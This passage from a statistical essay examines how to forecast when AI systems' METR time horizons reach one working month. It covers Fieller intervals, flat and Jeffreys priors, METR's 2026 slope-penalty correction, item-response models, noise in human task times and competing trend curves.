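P(crossing date ≤ *x*) = P(*a* + *b* *x* ≥ *c*)

Under the prior flat in *a*, *b* and log *σ*, the posterior for the line's height at *x* is a *t* distribution centred on the fitted value, with scale SE(*x*). The probability that the crossing has happened by *x* is therefore the probability that a *t* variable exceeds *T*(*x*). This probability is 2.5% when *T*(*x*) = 3.18 and 97.5% when *T*(*x*) = −3.18, which are the equations for Fieller's two limits. It is 50% when *T*(*x*) = 0, so the posterior median is the fitted crossing date, 26 December 2027.

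The match needs a positive slope, because a flat or falling line never reaches the threshold. For the five points, the posterior probability of a slope of zero or below is about 1 in 3,000, so this could move the limits by a few days at most. The Bayesian can also give a probability for any other date, such as a 98% chance that the trend line reaches one month by the end of 2028.

### When the slope is poorly determined

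Leaving out GPT-4 makes the interval much wider. The other four systems give a slope of 3.04 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.58 and only two degrees of freedom. The central date moves to late June 2027, but the 95% limits are now July 2026 and December 2036.

At 99% confidence, Fieller's set has no late limit. The critical value *t* rises to 9.92, which makes the coefficient *b̂*² − *t*²SE² negative, so the inequality holds outside the two roots instead of between them. The set contains every date before late April 2023 and every date after mid-February 2026. The earlier dates come from falling trend lines, which were above one month in the past and have declined since.

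von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain these cases with a picture. They plot the denominator on the horizontal axis and the numerator on the vertical one, so that a ratio is the steepness of a line through the origin. Around the estimated point they draw a confidence ellipse, and then the two lines through the origin that just touch it. If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, the wedge between these lines gives an ordinary interval. If the ellipse cuts the axis, the wedge includes a vertical line, and the ratio can be arbitrarily large with either sign. If the ellipse contains the origin, no ratio is excluded. For a trend line, that last case means that the data are compatible with a flat line at exactly the threshold.

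According to the guide *Ratios* (2007), the set is bounded only if the denominator differs significantly from zero at the chosen level. In Bayesian terms, the 95% set for a rising trend is bounded when the flat-prior probability that the slope is zero or negative is below 2.5%. For the four systems of 2025 that probability is 1.7%, so the 95% interval is bounded, but the 99% interval is not, because it requires a probability below 0.5%. A Bayesian who counts a line that never crosses as later than any date would also have to report "never" as the upper 99% limit.

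A method must sometimes give unbounded sets to keep its promised coverage. *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution* (Koschat, 1987) proves that no procedure for a ratio of two normal means has exact coverage and always gives a bounded interval. It also shows that Fieller's procedure is the only exact one within a large class of sensible procedures. For a trend line, this happens because a slope barely above zero puts the crossing centuries away but produces data that look just like data from a flat line. An interval that always ends at a finite date must miss many of those distant crossings.

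The average crossing date is also unreliable, because the integral that defines it diverges. The posterior density of the slope *b* is positive at zero, and the date grows like 1/*b* near zero, so the integral diverges even if the forecaster excludes falling lines. Von Luxburg and Franz note the same problem in frequentist estimation, where the estimated ratio has no expected value and so cannot be unbiased.

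The problem is easy to overlook because a computer simulation will still print an average. In 10,000 posterior draws for the four systems of 2025, the most distant crossing is usually more than a thousand years in the future or the past. That one draw moves the average by more than a month. The median hardly depends on how far away the extreme draws are, so forecasters should report medians and other quantiles.

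### The dispute of 1954

Fieller defended his method at a 1954 symposium on interval estimation, where Monica Creasy presented a rival solution. Creasy derived her limits by analogy with the fiducial limits for a difference of two means with possibly unequal variances. Fiducial inference was R. A. Fisher's attempt to obtain a probability distribution for an unknown quantity from the data without a prior.

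In the simplest case, a statistician observes two means, each with a standard error of one. The fiducial distribution for the true means is a pair of independent normal distributions centred on the observed values. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021) points out that this is identical to the Bayesian posterior from the usual default prior. Dividing one mean by the other gives a distribution for the ratio, and the middle 95% of that distribution is always finite.

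Fisher nevertheless sided with Fieller, whose intervals have exact coverage, according to *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, III. Marginalization* (2023). The other approach can do very badly in extreme cases. If the true numerator is 4 and the true denominator is 0.004, the true ratio is 1,000, but in practically every sample the fiducial distribution puts less than 1% of its probability above 1,000. Its middle 95% therefore almost never contains the true ratio. Fieller's set contains it 95% of the time, usually because the set is unbounded.

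Fieller's solution can produce a confidence set that is the whole line, in which case the statistician reports 95% confidence in a statement that is certainly true. *On Some Problems of Confidence Region Construction* (2021) calls such regions absurd and attributes them to the method of inference. It objects less to sets in two pieces, since inverting the ratio turns them into ordinary intervals. Statisticians still disagree, and *Objective Priors* (2011) cites this problem as one on which even frequentists have no consensus.

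For forecasting dates, Fieller's unbounded set seems to me the wrong thing to hide: it warns that the measurements alone do not establish growth.

A forecaster with other reasons to expect growth can express them in a prior, but even a prior meant to be neutral must be defined over a particular quantity.

### What the prior is flat over

People describe the same growth as 2.42 doublings a year or as a doubling time of 151 days. A prior that is flat in one of these quantities is not flat in the other. If *D* = 1/*b* is the doubling time in years, the rule for changing variables multiplies the prior density by the size of the derivative, known as the Jacobian:

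- flat in *b*: density in *b* is constant
- flat in *D*: density in *b* is |d*D*/d*b*| = 1/*b*²
- flat in log *D*: density in *b* is |d(log *D*)/d*b*| = 1/*b*

A slope of one doubling a year has the same prior density as the fitted slope in the first case, 5.8 times as much in the second and 2.4 times as much in the third. The crossing date is linear in the doubling time *D*, so a forecaster who regards all dates as equally likely is close to using the prior that is flat in *D*.

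Like the prior flat in *D*, the prior flat in log *D* gives no proper posterior unless *D* has an upper bound, because the likelihood stays positive at zero slope. The unnormalized posterior weight beyond any large *D* is a constant times ∫d*D*/*D*, which diverges, though only logarithmically. Adding more AI systems to the data would lower the constant but never make it zero.

A bound on the doubling time solves the formal problem, and the table shows its effect for the five points. The dates for the doubling-time priors are approximate because they leave out the small uncertainty in the line's height at the average release date.

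| Prior flat in | Longest doubling time allowed | Median doubling time | 95% credible interval | Late limit for the one-month date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings a year | No bound | 151 days | 124–193 days | October 2028 |
| Log doubling time | 10 years | 152 days | 127–207 days | Early 2029 |
| Log doubling time | 100 years | 152 days | 127–211 days | Early 2029 |
| Doubling time | 10 years | 154 days | 129 days–2.2 years | About 2040 |
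| Doubling time | 100 years | 157 days | 130 days–87 years | After 2600 |

The medians differ by less than a week, and the early limit for the date is mid-2027 in every row. The late limit depends almost entirely on the prior. With the prior flat in doubling time and an upper bound of 100 years, there is an 18% probability that horizons take more than ten years to double, even though they rose about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. That probability depends on the upper bound the forecaster chose, because the likelihood is almost the same for a doubling time of 20 years as for one of 90.

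The prior flat in log doubling time is the easiest of the three to defend. It gives doubling times of three to six months the same weight as those of six to twelve, and it is the same prior whether the forecaster measures growth in doublings per year or years per doubling. But it rules out shrinking horizons in advance. Its bound matters little here, because each tenfold increase in the bound adds only about 0.2% to the total weight.

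### Priors chosen by rule

Critics of flat priors have long objected to this dependence on the choice of quantity. *Objective Priors* gives the example of a standard deviation: a uniform prior on *σ* is not uniform on *σ*². Jeffreys's prior, which Phillips used in the unit-root dispute, avoids this dependence because it is proportional to the square root of the expected information. Changing from *b* to *D* multiplies the information by (d*b*/d*D*)², so it multiplies the prior by the Jacobian, |d*b*/d*D*|.

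For a straight line with a known noise level *σ*, the Fisher information about the slope is *S*/*σ*², which does not depend on the slope. Jeffreys's rule therefore gives a flat prior on the growth rate in doublings a year. A forecaster who applies the rule to the doubling time *D* gets the same prior, expressed as a density proportional to 1/*D*².

The rule works less well when there are further unknowns, which statisticians call nuisance parameters. It gives a prior proportional to 1/*σ*³ instead of 1/*σ* when applied to the intercept, slope and noise level together. With that prior, the five points yield a 95% credible interval of 133 to 175 days, but intervals built this way would contain the true slope in only 86% of repeated samples. Statisticians usually fix this by applying the rule separately to the coefficients and to the noise, which restores the 1/*σ* prior and the interval of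 124 to 193 days.

Statisticians choose a probability-matching prior so that 95% credible intervals also contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed in 1963 that, in regular problems with one unknown, Jeffreys's prior gives one-sided coverage with an error that shrinks like 1/*n* instead of the usual 1/√*n*. For the slope of a trend line with normal errors, the prior flat in *a*, *b* and log *σ* gives exact coverage, which is a frequentist reason to use it even if it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs.

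The match depends on the quantity of interest, though. For a ratio *ψ* of two normal means, *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015) cites a reference prior, which is designed to let the data dominate the inference about *ψ*. When the denominator is the other unknown, this prior is proportional to 1/√(1 + *ψ*²). In terms of the two means, its density falls with distance from the origin, whereas Jeffreys's prior for the means is flat. A forecaster who chose priors this way could end up with one for the growth rate and another for the crossing date, although both describe the same line. Koschat's result also implies that no prior can give credible intervals for a ratio that are always bounded and have exact coverage at every parameter value.

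*Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference* offers a compromise in which the statistician states only part of a prior. Its example assumes that the expected size of the ratio is at most 5 and assumes nothing about the other unknown. A bound on the doubling time is a cruder partial prior, but the forecaster still needs a full prior below the bound, and the table shows how much that choice can matter.

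## Priors inside the capability measurements

The horizons in the worked example are estimates from fitted success curves. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a prior on the curves' steepness, so a trend line through horizons estimated this way depends on that prior, even if the line is fitted by ordinary least squares.

### METR's success curve

For each AI system, METR gives the probability of success on a task of human length *t* as

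*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)])

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. Each time the task length doubles, the logarithm of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), falls by *β*. The 80% horizon lies 1.39/*β* doublings below the 50% horizon, so a shallow curve puts the two far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, METR's corrected figures are 12 hours at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of 0.41. The two horizons are not independent measurements, as METR (2026) cautions in a note on the metric's limitations, because the curve has only two parameters.

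METR looks for the *h* and *β* that maximise a weighted log-likelihood:

*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ[*S*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *S*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

*S*ᵢ is the share of attempts at task *i* that succeeded, and *w*ᵢ is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Eight attempts at one task therefore count as a single observation, and a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four. Repeated attempts at a task add little new information. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, an AI system's attempts at a task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time, whereas in METR's data they do so 83% of the time.

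### The penalty as a prior

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explained in a March 2026 note for METR that the software had been maximising something slightly different:

*C* × *L* − *β*², with *C* = 10

Dividing by *C* doesn't move the maximum, so this is the same as maximising *L* − *β*²/*C*. The exponential of that expression is the likelihood multiplied by exp(−*β*²/*C*), a factor with the shape of a normal density with mean zero and variance *C*/2. The penalised estimate is therefore the peak of a posterior with a normal prior on the slope and a flat prior on the logarithm of the horizon.

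A slope of zero would mean that an AI system does equally well on ten-second and ten-hour tasks. Nobody believes that, and half of the prior's weight is on negative slopes, which would mean that longer tasks are easier. Penalties of this kind are a standard precaution against unstable fits, and some software applies them by default. Without one, the fitted slope is infinite if a system passes every task below some length and fails every task above it.

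The prior's width relative to the data depends on how the software scales the weights, and the note's formula gives the log-likelihood only up to a constant factor. A rough calculation suggests that, with the weights as written above, the penalty would change the slope by well under 1%. That is too little to explain the effect METR reports, so the software presumably scales the weights down. If it scales them to sum to one, for example, the same penalty is more than a hundred times as strong.

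METR made the correction on 3 March 2026, according to the update log on its results page. It kept the penalty in its code but raised *C* to 100,000. This multiplies the prior's standard deviation by 100 regardless of how the weights are scaled, so the prior on the slope is now flat for practical purposes. METR considers the remaining effect negligible.

### How a prior on the slope moves the horizon

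The penalty acted only on the slope, but it also changed the 50% horizons. At the best fit, the derivative of *L* with respect to log *h* is zero, which requires

Σ *w*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) = 0

The curve's average predicted success rate has to equal the observed one. Most tasks are shorter than a strong system's horizon, and a shallower curve predicts less success on them. To keep the average the same, the curve has to shift towards longer tasks, which raises the horizon. For a weak system, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the curve shifts towards shorter tasks, which lowers the horizon.

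The effect is large for horizons near the long end of the suite. If the tasks lie evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, reducing the slope from 0.41 to 0.37 raises a 12-hour horizon to about 14.6 hours but does not change a horizon of five and a half minutes, the midpoint of that scale. This is consistent with METR's correction, which cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had also lowered 80% horizons for all systems.

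The prior made progress look faster because it raised the estimated horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones. In the five-system example, cutting the four 2025 horizons by the full 20% and leaving GPT-4's alone lengthens the doubling time from 151 to 159 days. That change is small compared with the interval of 124 to 193 days, but the interval did not account for it. METR's bootstrap does not account for the penalty's bias either, because it refits each resample with the same penalty. The doubling time of 131 days that METR published in January 2026 came from penalised horizons, so the comparison with Moss's 4.3 months was between two analyses that both used priors.

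### One slope for every AI system

Pulling slopes towards zero makes little sense, but pulling them towards their average might help, because each slope rests on limited data. Statisticians do this with a hierarchical prior, which treats the slopes of all the AI systems as draws from one normal distribution and estimates its mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ* from the data. If a system's own data give a slope *b*ⱼ with standard error *s*ⱼ, the combined estimate is approximately

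(*b*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ² + *μ*/*τ*²) / (1/*s*ⱼ² + 1/*τ*²)

Suppose a system's own slope is 0.41, with a standard error of 0.1 chosen for illustration, and the average slope is 0.58. If *τ* is also 0.1, the combined estimate is halfway between the two slopes, at 0.50. If *τ* is 0.02, the combined estimate is 0.57. As *τ* grows without limit, the prior becomes flat and each system keeps its own slope, while all systems share one slope as *τ* shrinks to zero.

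Barry tested the idea for METR by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, refitting the curve to the rest, and scoring its predictions for the missing family. The predictions kept improving as he pulled the slopes more strongly towards their average, so he tried the limiting case of a single shared slope. This had the lowest prediction error of all the methods he compared, on both of his measures. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own scoring and found that the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. So the flat prior that replaced METR's mistaken one predicts less well than the shared slope, which amounts to a far more informative prior than either.

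A fixed slope also prevents better results from lowering a model's time horizon, which can happen with METR's curve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve much shallower. Changing those failures to successes made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon.

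With the slope fixed, an extra success can only raise the horizon, and it raises it equally whether the task takes ten seconds or ten hours. This is because the log-odds of success are then a system's ability minus *β* log₂ *t*, and the part of the log-likelihood that depends on ability involves the results only through Σ *w*ᵢ*S*ᵢ, the weighted total of successes. Statisticians call this total a sufficient statistic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, gives this property as one reason for the special status of the Rasch model, a classic model of exam results in which every question has the same slope.

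The shared slope puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. On the evenly spaced tasks used above, changing the slope from 0.58 to 0.41 would alone raise the lower figure to about 13 hours, so the slope probably accounts for most of the gap. Lower prediction error across all systems doesn't prove that 8 hours 20 minutes is right for this one. If the newest systems have shallower curves, perhaps because they still make occasional careless mistakes, a common slope would understate their 50% horizons and so the growth rate.

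METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting the success curve, including curves with heavier tails and methods that assume no particular formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. The table shows some of the results. The figures not corrected for errors in the human times are approximate, since most are calculated from the percentage changes in METR's note.

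| Success curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50%, corrected for noise | 80%, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull curve | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |

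The choice of tasks affects the estimate at least as much as the curve does. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from a few public machine-learning research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

### Tasks as exam questions

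The exam-style statistical model that Moss fitted belongs to item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised tests. In its two-parameter version, the log-odds that system *j* completes task *i* are

*a*ᵢ(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ)

where *θ*ⱼ is the system's ability, *b*ᵢ is the task's difficulty, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. The random term that lets a task be harder or easier than expected for its length acts as a normal prior on its difficulty. The spread of that prior is itself estimated, and it turns out to be wide. A sizeable share of the tasks are as hard for AI systems as a typical task 22 times as long.

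With that much variation, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can refer to a one-hour task of typical difficulty or to one drawn at random. Suppose a system has an 80% chance on the typical task, and real tasks are either two units of log-odds easier or two units harder, in equal numbers. Its chances are then 97% on the easier tasks and 35% on the harder ones, for an average of 66%. It would average 80% only on shorter tasks. If its chance on the typical task is 50%, the two meanings give the same figure, because its chances on the easier and harder tasks are 88% and 12%, which average 50%.

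Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for randomly drawn ones. METR's estimate was about 15 minutes. Moss interpreted METR's method as measuring success on typical tasks and concluded that it overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, replied that the method comes closer to measuring success on randomly drawn tasks than on tasks of typical difficulty. METR fits its curve to attempts at all tasks near a given length, both easy and hard, and never estimates a typical difficulty. Barry agreed, adding that the curve already accounts for variation in difficulty because that variation makes the fitted slope shallower. Explicit averaging over difficulties is necessary only in a statistical model that represents difficulty separately, as Moss's does. Moss conceded that METR's figures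 don't describe typical tasks, but doubted that they describe randomly drawn ones either, since METR never does the averaging.

Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as the expected success rate on a random task of a given length, and a curve fitted directly to pooled attempts estimates that rate without further averaging. The fitted curve can still be inaccurate, because an average of many logistic curves is not exactly logistic.

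Even with the definition settled, the estimates differ widely. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes with Moss's figures of about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for randomly drawn ones. Barry's Bayesian model, which used METR's older suite and was also for randomly drawn tasks, gave 80% horizons for recent systems that were about twice METR's. One Bayesian analysis is therefore far below METR's figures and another is above them, a much wider gap than any between a flat-prior Bayesian and a frequentist using the same statistical model.

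Barry's explanation was that Moss had estimated a single spread of difficulties for all tasks, including those whose human times are expert guesses. Errors in the guesses then look like real variation in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon for randomly drawn tasks. Barry handled measured and guessed times separately and defined his horizons only on tasks with measured times. Moss found this plausible. Neither had run the other's model with this change, so the explanation remains untested.

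### Noise in the human times

Barry estimated the size of these errors in his note for METR. He compared the times of different people who had completed the same task, and compared guesses with measurements for tasks that had both. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of guesses fall within a factor of four. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation is 0.78 for attempts and 1.05 for guesses. Averaging two attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.55, which puts 80% of the averages within a factor of two.

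These errors bias the horizon estimates. The longest recorded task times are disproportionately overestimates, so the errors tend to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest systems. They also weaken the measured relation between task length and success, which flattens the curve and lowers 80% horizons.

A Bayesian can correct for this with a prior on the true lengths. Suppose those lengths have a median of ten minutes and a standard deviation of 2.5 in natural logarithms, and an expert guesses 16 hours for one task. The posterior median for that task's true length, before looking at how AI systems did on it, is about 8 hours. The correction would be much smaller for a measured time averaged from several attempts. METR's standard method and Moss's model take the recorded times as exact, which in effect means using a prior with no spread.

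METR tried a frequentist correction called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It adds more noise to the human times, refits the curve to 200 noisy datasets at each noise level, and measures how the horizon changes as the noise grows. It then extrapolates back to estimate the horizon with no noise. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but with the shared slope it lowered the horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The corrected horizons in the table are much closer together than the uncorrected ones, which suggests that the methods disagreed partly because they respond differently to noise.

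The correction is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, and Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%. If one extrapolates from Claude Opus 4.6 alone, a 36% cut would delay every crossing date by 0.64 doublings, or about three months at the five-system rate. The effect on the growth rate could be worse. Noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5, so it would mainly raise the newest points, making the trend line steeper as well as higher.

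### A prior estimated from the data

Nguyen and Fithian fitted their statistical models by maximum likelihood, yet their main model contains a prior. Its difficulties have three parts:

difficulty of task *i* = *f*(log₂ *t*ᵢ) + family effect + task effect

The function *f* is a flexible curve, called a spline, that can only rise or stay level. All 26 AI systems in the analysis share it, along with a single slope. The family and task effects are random effects, meaning that they come from normal distributions centred on zero whose spreads the analysts estimate. To calculate the likelihood of the results, the analysts average over every possible value of these effects:

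∫ P(results | difficulties) × (normal density of the difficulties) d(difficulties)

A Bayesian would write the same integral and call the normal density a prior. A full Bayesian would also put priors on the spreads and the function *f* and average over the uncertainty in them. Nguyen and Fithian instead choose the values that make the data most probable and then treat them as known, an approach called empirical Bayes. Chang, Porcino and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model*, describe this kind of fitting in item response theory as an empirical Bayesian procedure. For a questionnaire on work disability, they found that a fully Bayesian version with extra regularisation made better predictions.

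The prior affects difficulty estimates most for tasks with uninformative results. If no AI system has completed a task, maximum likelihood without random effects estimates its difficulty as infinite. With random effects, the estimate is finite and depends partly on how long the task takes a person and how hard the related tasks are. For each of the 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian plot the posterior mean difficulty, which they describe as combining the results with the model's prior for a task of that length.

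The main finding is that *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take 20 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 3 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To test whether the extra flexibility helps, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their model had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures, and so did a simpler version with the spline but no random effects. Most of the intervals for single systems include zero difference, so the evidence for an improvement comes from combining results across systems. The clearest gains were for systems with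 horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

The flat region of the success curve affects the fitted trend as well as old and obsolete systems, because GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes lies in it and GPT-4 has the most influence on the five-system line. In that region, a small change in ability or in the analysis can produce a large change in the horizon. Doubling GPT-4's horizon to seven minutes would lengthen the fitted doubling time from 151 to 181 days, while halving it would shorten the doubling time to 129 days. These changes are hypothetical and are not Nguyen and Fithian's estimates.

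Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential pattern. Their estimates of ability, after rescaling, match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizon estimates do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But a steady trend in ability produces steady growth in the horizon only while *f* is straight, and nobody has measured *f* beyond about 30 hours, less than a fifth of the one-month threshold.

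### When a frequentist measurement is free of priors

Like METR's trend data, the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a method that has included a penalty. The index, published by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, fitting 1,324 scores of 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. The method predicts each score with a logistic curve like the one in item response theory, using a capability for each system and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark.

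They fit it by least squares with a penalty on squared parameter values, with a default strength of 0.1, and state that the index uses the same approach. If that means adding 0.1 times the sum of squared parameters to the sum of squared errors, the penalty is again a normal prior centred on zero. If scores typically miss the curve by ten percentage points, the prior's standard deviation would be about 0.3 capability units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart on this scale, so such a prior could noticeably shift the estimated capability of a system with only a few benchmark results, but would matter much less for one with dozens.

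Some of the constraints in that fit are harmless. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero is. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande and fix that benchmark's slope at one. These are choices of unit, like measuring temperature in Celsius, and contain no information about AI progress.

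A capability measurement is free of priors, in the sense of the flat-prior equivalence described earlier, if its fit has no penalty strong enough to matter, no random effects and no pooling of information across systems. METR's standard horizons have met that condition since 3 March 2026, but its earlier ones did not. The shared-slope horizons, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates and the scores in Ho and colleagues' paper don't meet it either, although most statisticians would call their methods frequentist. The logistic curve is a further assumption, which a flat prior doesn't remove.

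Priors can improve a measurement, and on METR's tasks the methods that pool information predict unseen results more accurately. But the resulting points shouldn't be treated as raw data. A growth rate fitted to penalised horizons depends partly on the prior implied by the penalty, so a forecaster who calls it prior-free is mistaken. A forecaster who adds a prior on the growth rate uses two priors and has examined only one. Moss avoids this by fitting everything in one step, so that every prior appears in one statistical model. Forecasters who have only the published points can ask for the fit to be repeated with a weaker penalty.

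## Choosing the shape of the trend

Even Moss's one-step fit requires choosing a curve for ability over time. The match between the *t* interval and the flat-prior interval assumes a straight line. O'Hagan and Ročková (2025) note in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* that people have long taunted Bayesians about their priors, although in a likelihood-based analysis the choice of statistical model is "far more consequential".

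The five AI systems are enough to show the effect. Adding a curvature term gives

*y* = *a* + *b* *x* + *q* *x*²

where the growth rate changes by 2*q* doublings a year with each year that passes. Least squares puts *q* at 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to 1.43, and a Bayesian with flat priors gets the same interval. The data therefore leave open whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. Yet the fitted curve reaches a horizon of one working month in April 2027, more than eight months before the straight line does. Switching among priors that are flat in the growth rate, the doubling time or its logarithm moves the median date by six weeks at most, although it can move the late limit much further.

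### Four curves through the same results

Moss tried four curves for ability over time. The first is a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially. The second adds a quadratic term, which lets growth accelerate. The third is a power law, which can bend upwards or downwards, and the fourth is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. Individual systems scatter randomly around each curve. The newest system in the data is GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

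| Curve for ability | One-month horizon, mean date | 95% credible interval | 125-year horizon, mean date | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
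| Saturating | Almost never reached | – | Almost never reached | – |

Each credible interval covers only the uncertainty about one curve. For the 125-year horizon, the linear curve's interval begins 18 months after the quadratic curve's mean date. Changing from linear to quadratic moves the mean date by ten months for the one-month horizon and by 31 months for the 125-year horizon. The second shift is larger because the curves keep separating after the last measurement.

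Moss compared the curves' predictions using two scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It was 0.067 for every curve. ELPD-LOO is the sum of the log probabilities that a curve gives to each actual result when fitted to all the others. The four totals were within about six points of each other. These totals are sums over several thousand results and have sampling error, so a six-point gap can't simply be read as a log-likelihood ratio, which would mean odds of 400 to 1.

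Near-ties like this are also likely when each held-out result is one system's performance on one task, as is usual. The system's results on the other tasks already closely determine its ability, so the curve over time adds almost nothing to the prediction, whether or not the curve is right. The tie is evidence that the curves describe the past equally well, but this test was unlikely to distinguish them. Holding out whole systems, preferably the newest, would be a harder test.

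Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so any forecast from this curve would repeat the prior. The power law's posterior gave no support to growth slower than exponential, but the saturating curve, which does slow down, fitted about as well.

Thomas Kwa replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted all four curves to the combined data, and the scores moved even closer together, to within about three points. The early systems produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

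AI coding assistants chose the priors on the parameters, and Moss judged those priors reasonable. Because the curves are tied, the weights on the curves matter more. In Moss's example, a forecaster who is sure that growth is superexponential splits the weight equally between the quadratic curve and the power law, and expects the 80% horizon on randomly drawn tasks to reach 125 years in about April 2031. The linear curve gives August 2034. For tasks of typical difficulty, the same forecaster expects June 2030, about ten months earlier, so a tenfold disagreement about 80% horizons matters less here than the choice of curve.

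### A sigmoid fitted in minutes

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani got a very different forecast by fitting a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows fastest at its inflection point and then slows towards a ceiling. They put the inflection at 6 June 2025, so on their fit the slowdown had already begun. Kwa and colleagues had also considered a sigmoid, but put its inflection far in the future.

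Much of the disagreement can come from the scale on which errors are measured. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. On a log scale, a 20% error counts the same for every system. Without the logarithm, a 20% error is 64 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 42 seconds for GPT-4. Squaring makes the Claude Opus 4.5 error count about 8,400 times as much, so the fit depends mostly on the longest horizons.

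A sigmoid fitted to the five systems' horizons in minutes has its inflection in late July 2025 and a ceiling of just under seven hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 passed in February 2026. The curve puts GPT-4's horizon at about three seconds instead of three and a half minutes, but that sixtyfold error makes up less than 4% of the total squared error. Measured in minutes, the sigmoid's squared error is a quarter of the best-fitting exponential's.

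Fitting the sigmoid to the logarithms of the same five horizons gives no inflection. Every sigmoid bends downwards on a log scale, but the five points bend slightly upwards overall. The best fit is therefore the straight line, which a sigmoid approaches as its inflection moves later.

METR's intervals are a reason to fit the trend on a log scale. Least squares in minutes assumes every horizon is uncertain by the same number of minutes. METR's 95% interval is about five minutes wide for GPT-4 and more than nine hours wide for Claude Opus 4.5, but the two are equally wide on a log scale, because each upper limit is 4.3 times the lower one. A forecaster who cares mainly about frontier systems can leave out old ones without assuming that GPT-4's horizon is uncertain by hours.

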